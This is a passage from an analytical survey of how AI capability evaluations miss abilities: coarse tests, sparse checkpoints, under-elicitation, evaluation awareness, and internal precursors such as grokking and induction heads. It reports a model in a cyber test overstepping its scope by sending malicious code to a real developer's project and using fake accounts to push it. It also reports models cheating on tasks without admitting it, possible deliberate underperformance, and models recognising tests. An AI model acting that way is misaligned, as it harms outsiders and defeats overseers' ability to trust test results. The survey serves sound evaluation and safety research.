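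In one experiment, a model with 9 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying, since no more than about half of the tokens in any group involved a carry. POLCA found a group in which 97% did. In addition, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had their sharpest turn after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. Every curve has a sharpest turn somewhere, so the 35.5% figure doesn't show that these late changes were large. The group made up almost entirely of carrying tokens is better evidence that POLCA finds real skills.

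In a second model, which had 40 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found mostly grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The method selects its directions using checkpoints from the whole run, so in this form it can only be used after training ends, and it takes a lot of computation for large models. As a monitor, it could at best show that the model had learned something, and a person would still have to work out what that was from what the tokens in each group have in common.

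An evaluator can tell in advance whether dilution will hide an improvement by multiplying the share of the test that depends on the ability by the largest plausible improvement, then comparing the result with the normal variation between checkpoints. For example, if five of a benchmark's 1,000 questions require a skill, a model that masters it gains at most half a percentage point.

### Scores stuck at zero

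Even a test of only one ability can miss it if the model rarely succeeds and the test includes too few attempts. The table shows how often this happens when attempts are independent.

| True success rate | Chance of zero passes in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 63% |
| 1% | 37% | over 99.9% |

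If a model's true success rate on a task is 0.1%, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts will see no successes 90% of the time, but a user who makes 1,000 attempts will probably get at least one. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 attempts rule out only success rates above about 3%. How much this matters depends on whether the user can recognise a success. An attacker can run a thousand candidate exploits and keep the one that works, but testing a thousand recipes for a chemical weapon would be slow and dangerous.

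A score of zero can also hide rapid progress. If the success rate rises a hundredfold between two models, from 0.001% to 0.1%, both models will most likely score zero on a test with 100 attempts.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) deals with this problem by letting the number of attempts vary. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a task until a set number r have passed, usually one or two, then estimates the success rate by dividing r by the number of attempts. If r is 1 and the first pass comes on attempt 20,000, the estimate is 0.005%. Sampling stops at a limit, such as 100,000 attempts, even if fewer than r answers have passed.

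They also derive how this success rate should grow with the size of the model. The probability of producing a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the loss on each token falls as a power of the model's size N, the success rate is

exp(−c · N^−α)

where c and α are constants fitted to the task and c · N^−α is the total loss over the answer. Suppose the total loss is 11.5 nats, which gives a success rate of 0.001%. Halving it gives a success rate of 0.3%, halving it again gives 5.6%, and a third halving gives 24%. A test with 100 attempts would most likely score zero for the first two models in this sequence, then about six for the third. PassUntil could measure the rise from the start.

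Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Using only the smaller models, they predicted the largest model's performance on a code-writing test to within 0.05%. But on some tasks, success grew faster than the formula behind their predictions allows. An evaluator who extrapolated from small models on such a task would underestimate the performance of larger ones.

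PassUntil also works only where guessing has almost no chance of success. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model becomes able to answer four out of 100 questions and guesses the rest, its expected score rises to 28%, which is within the ordinary variation from guessing. Even on suitable tasks, a single pass gives only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If the first pass comes on attempt 20,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 790,000 to one in 5,400, so the method relies on averaging over many tasks. It also needs attempts that are cheap and can be marked automatically. If each attempt at a long hacking task costs a dollar, reaching the limit on a single task costs $100,000.

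More attempts can also reveal rare behaviour in a model before its release. A developer may test a few thousand queries, but users will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small test to estimate what will happen at larger volumes. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour. These probabilities differ between queries even when no answer in the test shows the behaviour, and the highest ones inform the estimate.

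The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by a constant factor. Suppose the top one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure each time it is sampled, and the top one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative logarithm falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If this continues, the best query among 10,000 should produce a failure about 0.2% of the time, and the best among 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. Sampling each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced no failures.

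Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of a particular harmful text from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less computation than sampling but is only a proxy for useful help. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted all the queries instead of only the highest-scoring ones. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were far off.

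The fit uses only the ten highest-scoring queries, so it depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. It also assumes that real users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which is a poor assumption about attackers, who change their approach when something fails. A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), used risk estimates for 30% of 7,725 queries to model the risk on the other 70%. But both parts came from the same 309 questions in 25 paraphrases each, so this test also assumes that new queries will resemble the ones already tested.

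An evaluator should suspect that a test is stuck at its minimum when several models score exactly zero, or exactly what guessing would give, even though other tests show clear differences between them. Opus 4.6 was only just above this level in the Firefox experiment, where it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Running earlier models until they succeeded might have shown whether the success rate was already rising.

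### Scores near the maximum

A test also stops being informative when models answer nearly every question correctly. MMLU, a benchmark of questions on subjects from history to genetics, was a standard measure of language models for several years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% by answering correctly, and MMLU can't show any further progress.

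METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, designed a measure that should last longer. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. To estimate this, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails, but its original suite of software tasks had few of the longer ones. The tasks used in the calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the hardest took about 30 hours.

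METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to about eight or 20 hours.

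Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a time horizon of about five hours. The lower end of the new interval is barely above that, and the upper end is 13 times as high. So METR's measurement was compatible with both almost no improvement and a very large one. Cotra had other evidence, including AI agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, and concluded that her January forecast for the end of 2026 was much too low.

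When the interval is this wide, whether a monitor raises a warning depends on the rule it uses. Suppose a developer regards a time horizon of 40 hours as dangerous. A monitor that compares only the central estimate of 12 hours with this level raises no warning, even though the interval includes 40 hours. A safer rule is to raise a warning unless the upper end of the interval is below the dangerous level. Under that rule, Opus 4.6 would have triggered a warning, and the correct response would have been to find harder tasks.

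Even away from the maximum, the same change in the time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model therefore needs a much larger improvement to go from 30 minutes to five hours than from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who sets the safety buffer as a multiple of the time horizon should check where on the scale the model's time horizon lies.

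The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's time horizon, which is what a monitor with a fixed threshold depends on.

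In November 2026 METR published results from a harder suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. Still, the longer tasks should again reveal differences between models that could complete nearly all of the old suite.

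Some of the open-ended tasks have the opposite problem. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A score of zero doesn't show how close the models came, or whether newer models came closer than older ones. Grading each design on a scale would be more informative, provided the graders agreed on what makes a design better.

Adding harder tasks is expensive and helps only temporarily. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take that much time away from their jobs. Newsroom America reports that time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot. At that rate, if a suite's longest tasks were four times the best model's horizon, the best model would reach them in about eight months.

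The warning signs that a test is too coarse are an uncertainty interval that extends much further above the estimate than below it, an estimate that changes a lot when one task is removed, and nearly equal scores for successive models. An evaluator can check the previous model's results for these signs before relying on the test for the next model.

### Checkpoints too far apart

Even a very sensitive test will miss a transition that begins and ends between two checkpoints. If a transition is shorter than the gap between checkpoints and is equally likely to begin at any point, the chance that a checkpoint falls inside it is its length divided by the gap. With ten evenly spaced checkpoints and a transition that lasts 2% of the run, the chance is 20%. The other 80% of the time, the ability is absent at one checkpoint and fully formed at the next.

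A monitor that depends on seeing the ability half-formed will then usually raise no warning before the ability is complete. A monitor that detects the finished ability will raise one, but on average half a checkpoint interval after completion, which is two and a half days in a 50-day run with ten checkpoints. To guarantee three checkpoints during the transition, the developer would need about 150 in total.

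The widely spaced OLMo checkpoints probably begin after induction heads have formed, which would leave out that whole transition. Small experiments can avoid this problem by saving checkpoints often, because their checkpoints take up little storage. Kangaslahti and colleagues computed POLCA's values every 20 steps in a 10,000-step run, which gave them 500 measurements. They warn that measuring this often may be infeasible for larger models, and that fewer checkpoints would give the method less signal. For a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, 500 checkpoints would take up a petabyte, and each would still have to be tested.

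Developers therefore tend to have frequent measurements that are too general and specific ones that are too rare. They can log the average loss at every step with almost no extra computation, but it barely changes when a narrow ability does. A suite of day-long tasks measures an ability more directly but takes too long to run every few minutes. As a compromise, they can compute the loss on a few thousand tokens chosen because predicting them requires the ability. This is quick enough to repeat every few hundred steps and mostly avoids averaging the ability with unrelated text, but it works only for abilities that someone has thought to look for.

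The quantisation model is a tentative guide to spacing checkpoints. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum may be inversely proportional to how often it is useful. If so, rarer skills arrive later and probably take longer to form, so checkpoints can be further apart as training goes on. If each checkpoint's step count is 5% higher than the last, about 95 checkpoints would cover the run from the 1% mark to the end. A change of data or the start of post-training could disrupt this pattern, so it would be wise to space checkpoints closely again at those points.

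Tested checkpoints are too far apart if an ability goes from nearly absent to nearly complete between two neighbouring ones, or is already present in the earliest. The scores then don't show whether the ability appeared abruptly or gradually. If the developer saved other checkpoints between the two neighbours, evaluators can test the middle one, then keep halving the interval that contains the change. With 63 untested checkpoints in between, six tests are enough to find the adjacent pair between which the score crosses a chosen level. Testing a few more on either side shows how long the transition lasted, and so how closely to space checkpoints in the next run.

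## When the model has the ability but the test does not bring it out

A test can be sensitive enough and run often enough but still miss an ability because the evaluator didn't get the model to use it. The score is then only a lower bound on what the model can do. The gap between that score and the model's best possible performance is called *under-elicitation*.

A pass is close to conclusive evidence that the model has the ability, unless the model only appeared to complete a difficult task and actually cheated by exploiting a weakness in the task or its environment. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. Evaluators should therefore read the record of a surprising pass before counting it.

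### From 5% to 100% with the same model

The best-known case of under-elicitation involves buffer overflows. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there, and the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it. An attacker who controls the excess can sometimes crash the program or take it over. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, included buffer overflow tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws. Google's Project Naptime then gave the model a better *scaffold*, the software that supplies a model with tools and lets it work in several steps. Barnett and Thiergart report that with this scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts.

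If an evaluator had set the alarm level at 50%, the same model would have triggered a warning in the second set-up but not in the first.

It isn't clear that more attempts with the original set-up would have closed the gap, because an evaluator can't tell from an average success rate how the successes were spread across tasks. If GPT-4 Turbo had a 5% chance on every task at each attempt, 24 attempts would have been enough to solve about 71% of the tasks. But the average would also be 5% if the model always solved one task in 20 and never solved the others, and in that case more attempts would not have helped.

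Evaluators still find such gaps. By April 2026, UK AISI had published evidence that larger evaluation budgets reveal higher success rates on cyber tasks. Another recent example concerns models' ability to tell whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use. An earlier benchmark had chosen five questions based on their performance and cost with GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) chose questions separately for each model. They measured the ability by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

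The fixed questions underestimated the ability by up to 0.08, a much smaller gap than Naptime's, but a single question could underestimate it far more. The procedure picked the same question for five of the six models, yet on the sixth, GPT-5.4, that question worked no better than guessing. With other questions, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.82. An evaluator who had first tried the question on the other five models would have had good reason to trust it, and so would have concluded that GPT-5.4 lacked the ability.

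### Bounding the users or bounding the model

How much elicitation is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to rule out. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on some measure of harm from a model in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors it inserts into a company's code each month. The essay distinguishes two purposes of elicitation that involve similar techniques but need different evidence.

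One use of red-teaming is to estimate the most that human users could do with the model. The testers stand in for the attackers, so the evaluator has to compare the two groups' skill and labour. The essay's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to use the model and are probably each more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

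Testers are harder to compare with stronger attackers. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody outside government knows how capable the best state hackers are, because that information is classified. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, but these advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Attackers can then work on the model for years with methods that did not exist when the testers finished, and no red team can match the combined work of everyone who does machine-learning research. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test as methods improve and withdraw the model if the result changes.

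The other purpose is to put an upper bound on what the model itself might do in deployment. The skill of human users is no longer a limit here, because something in the model's work might bring out an ability the testers never found. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task. It might pick up what it lacks from material it reads while working, and the evaluator would have no good way to predict this.

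A model may do worse in a test than in deployment for several reasons. It may have learned an aversion to harmful tasks, or it may imitate what a person would write instead of working out the best answer. It may also underperform deliberately. Developers address the more ordinary causes by testing a "helpful-only" version, trained to carry out any request. If that version's training includes some dangerous tasks, a general aversion to them should disappear. This method is less reliable when the model underperforms only on the tasks in the evaluation, since helpful-only training may not include those.

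An evaluator therefore has to say which bound a result supports. Results from a red team far more skilled than amateur hackers are good evidence about what amateurs can do with a model, but much weaker evidence about what the model would do by itself.

### When fine-tuning closes the gap

Further training is the most direct way to get better performance out of a model. The developer fine-tunes it on some of the dangerous tasks and tests it on others. This removes underperformance only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, better answers get a higher training score, and the training is effective enough to change the behaviour.

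Known software flaws can meet these conditions. Suppose a developer has working exploits for 1,000 flaws, trains the model on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. If the model could already exploit such flaws but wasn't doing so, the training should bring the ability out.

The method fails when nobody can supply the examples. A model might discover a type of flaw that no person has found, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers can't train on examples they don't have. Redwood Research thinks the problem may become serious only when models are far better than people, because people can spend much longer on each answer, such as a week writing or judging one that a model produces in five minutes.

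Fine-tuning on human examples can also fail to bring out a model's ability even when people can do the task. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as people do. An agent trained to imitate people might give up a strategy that suits it better, so its score after fine-tuning would understate what it can do.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples if a computer can mark the results. A program can check whether an exploit works without being able to write one, so Barnett and Thiergart's objection is weaker there. But the model has to succeed sometimes to learn this way. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 training attempts will contain no success. Where people have to grade the answers, they may not notice that the model could have done better.

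Training meant to bring out an ability can also cause a false alarm by teaching the model an ability it did not have. This is more likely the closer the training tasks are to the test tasks, but if they are too different, the training may not bring out the ability at all. How much a false alarm matters depends on the deployment. If users can fine-tune the model themselves, an ability that is quick to teach is nearly as worrying as one the model already has.

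### Plotting the score against effort

An evaluator can check for under-elicitation by recording the best score reached after each increase in effort. Effort can mean attempts, computation, or days of work by skilled testers. Doubling the effort at each step works well, because the evaluator can then see how much the latest doubling added. Suppose the alarm level is 50% and two models give these results:

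| Person-days of elicitation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 27% |
| 2 | 14% | 34% |
| 4 | 22% | 37% |
| 8 | 30% | 38% |
| 16 | 38% | 38% |

Both models finish at 38%, and neither sets off the alarm. But Model A has gained eight points with every doubling of effort. If that continues, it will reach 50% after about 45 person-days, which a team of four could complete within 12 working days. The lack of an alarm is therefore very weak evidence that people with that much time could not get Model A to 50%. Model B gained almost nothing from the last 12 person-days, so more work of the same kind would probably not set off the alarm.

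A flat curve suggests only that more effort of the same kind won't raise the score. If the evaluators of GPT-4 Turbo had just reworded prompts, they might have seen the curve flatten at 5% and stopped, even though a new scaffold would have raised the score to 71%. It is safer to finish by trying something different, such as a new scaffold, fine-tuning, or a second team that has not seen the first team's work. If the score jumps, the curve was flat only because the testers had run out of ideas. A curve that is flat at zero is even weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because progress may be too small for the test to register.

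The curve can also rise by luck, because someone who tries enough prompts will find one that happens to do well on the test tasks. Li and colleagues compared 21,699 combinations for each model to find the best set of up to five questions out of 20. To guard against lucky results, they chose the combination using 20% of their conversations and checked it on others they had held back. On the held-back conversations, the score levelled off at about five to seven questions. That is reasonable evidence that adding more questions from the same pool would not have helped, though a different method might have.

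Before testing starts, evaluators should write down how much effort the relevant attackers could put in. If the score is still rising when they reach that amount, they should continue. If they have to stop earlier, they should report how fast the score was rising when they stopped, because "38% and rising by eight points per doubling of effort" is a very different finding from "38%".

### Models that recognise a test

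More effort doesn't solve the problem if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *Evaluation awareness* is the ability to tell a test from real use. Li and colleagues measured it with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Both sets included ordinary chats and records of agents using tools. The evaluations came from 13 benchmarks, including some that developers use in their own safety reports. Twelve models judged the transcripts. After reading a transcript, a judge answered several questions, such as whether the purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

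All 12 models did much better than guessing. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Developers have released stronger models since, so these numbers probably understate how well current models do.

Part of the measurement reflects writing style. Every judge rated real conversations as more natural when a Claude model had written the replies, and the choice of model explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. In one experiment, judges also labelled real conversations as tests about half the time, so they were far from certain. The benchmark measures what a model can work out when asked. It doesn't show whether the model would think of the question during a test, or act on the answer. Li and colleagues also assume the models answer honestly, which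 nobody has tested.

Developers' reports give some idea of how often models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic calls the rate for the later Mythos 5 significant and adds that the model does not always say so when it is aware of being tested. Counting the times a model mentions being tested therefore gives another lower bound, in this case on how often it suspects a test.

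More realistic tests can reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Whether a model recognises a test therefore depends partly on the test, and an evaluator can measure this recognition for a specific monitor.

### Two explanations for a score of zero

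In October 2026 UK AISI and Anthropic reached different conclusions about why newer models had behaved better in a test. They had both investigated an incident in July, when UK AISI was testing how well models could break into a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software developer's project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

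To find out how common this was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In each, they gave a model a hacking challenge with a permitted target and notes on earlier failed attempts, then recorded whether it attacked an outsider instead. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

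| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
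| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

This test measures what a model is inclined to do, while a capability monitor measures what it can do. But in both cases, it is unclear whether the result would hold under other conditions. GPT-5.5 scored zero mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 scored zero while reasoning that an attack would be wrong, and the dispute is about results like this one.

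XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to the training, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards.

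The two positions may both be right, since training and recognition could each have lowered the rate. The score doesn't show how much each contributed. Both explanations predict a rate near zero on a test that the model recognises, so that result is little evidence for one over the other. A test that the newer models do not recognise would be much more informative, because if the rate stayed near zero there, recognition could not be the main explanation.

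A model's awareness that it is being tested can also inflate results. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet, so its 32% could be too high.

Järviniemi and colleagues also show how much the form of a test matters. They returned Mythos 5 to the point just before the July attack and added to its notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With more evidence, the model more often answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample. A monitor that relied on questions would have raised no warning about this behaviour, while one that used the task would have caught it every time.

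### How much failure under strong elicitation is worth

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a model's failure on an evaluation is not strong evidence by itself that the model lacks the ability. This is right when evaluators put little effort into the test, but it is too general, because good elicitation makes a test less likely to miss an ability. Redwood Research treats how well elicitation works as an empirical question, which seems the better view because evaluators can gather evidence about it.

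A model's scores can give some evidence of whether it is holding back. Models usually do worse on harder problems, and scores often follow a trend from one model to the next. It would be suspicious if a model failed easy problems but solved hard ones, or if its score on one ability suddenly dropped. Results without such irregularities are mildly reassuring for well-studied abilities, but less so for abilities where nobody knows what score to expect.

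Redwood Research also argued that models were barely capable of the reasoning that deliberate underperformance requires. That argument predates the 2026 models, and the results on evaluation awareness have weakened it. More recently, Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found no deliberate underperformance. But the miss rate of that monitoring is unknown, so it may have missed cases. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident at the company, because the model's reasoning contained invalid justifications for that behaviour.

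Even with such doubts, strong elicitation can greatly lower the estimated risk. In the earlier example, with a 20% prior and a 5% false-alarm rate, no warning from a test with a 60% miss rate left a 13.6% probability that the model had the ability. Suppose the evaluator starts again from the same prior with a helpful-only model, fine-tuning, a good scaffold and a second red team, and this whole procedure has a 5% miss rate. If it raises no warning, the probability falls from 20% to 1.3%. If there is also a 10% chance that the procedure cannot detect the ability at all, perhaps because the model recognises every version of the test, the average miss rate is 14.5% and the probability falls to 3.7%.

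That is still less than a fifth of the starting figure, and most of what remains comes from the possible blind spot. Developers who argue in a safety case that a model can't cause a catastrophe therefore need evidence about the blind spot as well as a long list of failed attempts. That evidence will be easier to get for misuse by amateurs than for a model acting on its own, because a red team can be more capable than the amateurs it stands in for.

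## Warning signs inside the network and how far they have been validated

A behavioural test only measures what a model does, so it can miss an ability that the model holds back or one that nobody has found the right prompt for. Measurements inside the network avoid this problem. They may also give earlier warning, because the parts an ability relies on can form before the ability appears. Researchers have seen this happen in small networks, but there is much less evidence that anyone can use this to monitor a model during training.

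### Why the parts can come first

Some abilities depend on several parts, each almost useless without the others. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model in which performance depends on the product of three parts, a × b × c. Training strengthens a in proportion to b × c, so a improves very slowly while b and c are weak. The same is true of b and c.

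In the simplest version, each part is a single number that starts at 0.1 and should reach 1. If all three grow together, each has a strength x that changes at the rate

dx/dt = x²(1 − x³)

The product starts at 0.001. It takes about 8 units of time to reach 0.1, then only 2 more to reach 0.9. But each part has already doubled after 5 units, when the product is still 0.008 and a behavioural test would show almost nothing. A monitor that fired when one part had doubled would give about 4 units of warning before the product reached 0.5.

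This kind of warning is possible only if someone knows what the parts are and can measure them separately.

### Grokking

*Grokking* is when a network quickly learns to answer its training examples correctly but answers new ones correctly only after much more training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail what happens during the delay. They trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) before rising to nearly 100%.

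By examining a finished network, they found that it treats addition as rotation. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles for a and b, and scores each possible answer c with terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Every such term equals 1 when c is correct. For wrong answers, terms with different values of k partly cancel. This network used five values of k, called key frequencies. Removing these five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

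They then defined two progress measures and applied them to earlier stages of training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the network's output keeps only the key frequencies, so it falls as the general method forms. *Excluded loss* is the loss on training examples when the key frequencies are removed from the output, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Progress measures |
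|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

*Weight decay*, which constantly pushes the network towards smaller weights during training, caused this switch. The general method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so training gradually built it up and then removed the memorised answers. A behavioural monitor would have given no warning for about 8,000 epochs while the general method was forming.

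An evaluator could not have used these progress measures during the original run, because both require the key frequencies, which were identified from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, whichever ones those were. That measure rose sharply only in the last phase, when the test loss was also dropping. They say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

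Grokking is also a special case. When Nanda and colleagues gave the networks enough data, training and test loss fell together. Language models learn from far more varied data and usually see each text only a few times, so they may not show a closely equivalent delay.

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

The best-known precursor in language models is the *previous-token head*, which an induction head normally needs to work. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada" again. To predict "Lovelace", the induction head has to find the token that followed the earlier "Ada". But an attention head compares the current token only with each candidate token, not with the token before the candidate. A previous-token head in an earlier layer solves this by adding information to each token about the one before it. Olsson and colleagues explain that this is why one-layer models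 do not form induction heads.

They tested the explanation by changing the architecture so that every head could combine a token's information with that of its predecessor. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. This is good evidence that a lack of access to the previous token had been holding the ability back. A network with the new architecture no longer needs a separate previous-token head, so a monitor looking for one could give no warning as the ability developed.

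Even in a standard network, the previous-token head is only one of the parts that determine when induction appears. Singh and colleagues trained two-layer networks to label an image by matching it to one of two labelled images shown just before. In one experiment they gave the network a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the start, and the ability still appeared suddenly. The network also had to learn to match the image to the right example and copy that example's label. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of image, and copying took longer when there were more labels. Each change delayed the ability.

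The previous-token head is therefore more useful for ruling the ability out than for predicting when it will appear. If the ability needs this head and the head is missing, the model cannot have the ability yet. Once the head has formed, the remaining delay depends on how hard the other parts are to learn.

An internal measurement can also appear to change before behaviour does because it is more sensitive than the behavioural measurement. In the run that Aoyama and colleagues plot, the induction-head score rose slightly before the model's accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence. But accuracy counts a prediction only if the correct token is the model's top choice, so it doesn't change when that token moves from last place among 50,257 to second. The correct token's average rank improved at about the same time as the internal score, so a finer behavioural test would have given much the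 same warning.

### The local learning coefficient

Unlike progress measures such as Nanda's, the *local learning coefficient* (LLC) does not require a known mechanism. It measures how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep its loss low, which is a rough guide to how much structure the network has learned.

As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by no more than ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. If the loss depends on one weight and rises with the square of any change in it, λ is ½, and making ε 100 times smaller leaves a tenth of the volume. With two such weights, λ is 1 and only a hundredth is left. Weights that don't affect the loss add nothing to λ. In practice, researchers sample random weight settings near the current one and estimate the LLC from their average increase in loss.

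Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC in a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then looked for what the model had learned in each stage:

- Up to step 900, it learned which tokens tend to follow each other.
- Up to step 6,500, it learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions.
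- Up to step 8,500, previous-token heads formed.
- Up to step 17,000, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved.
- In the last stage, they found no significant change.

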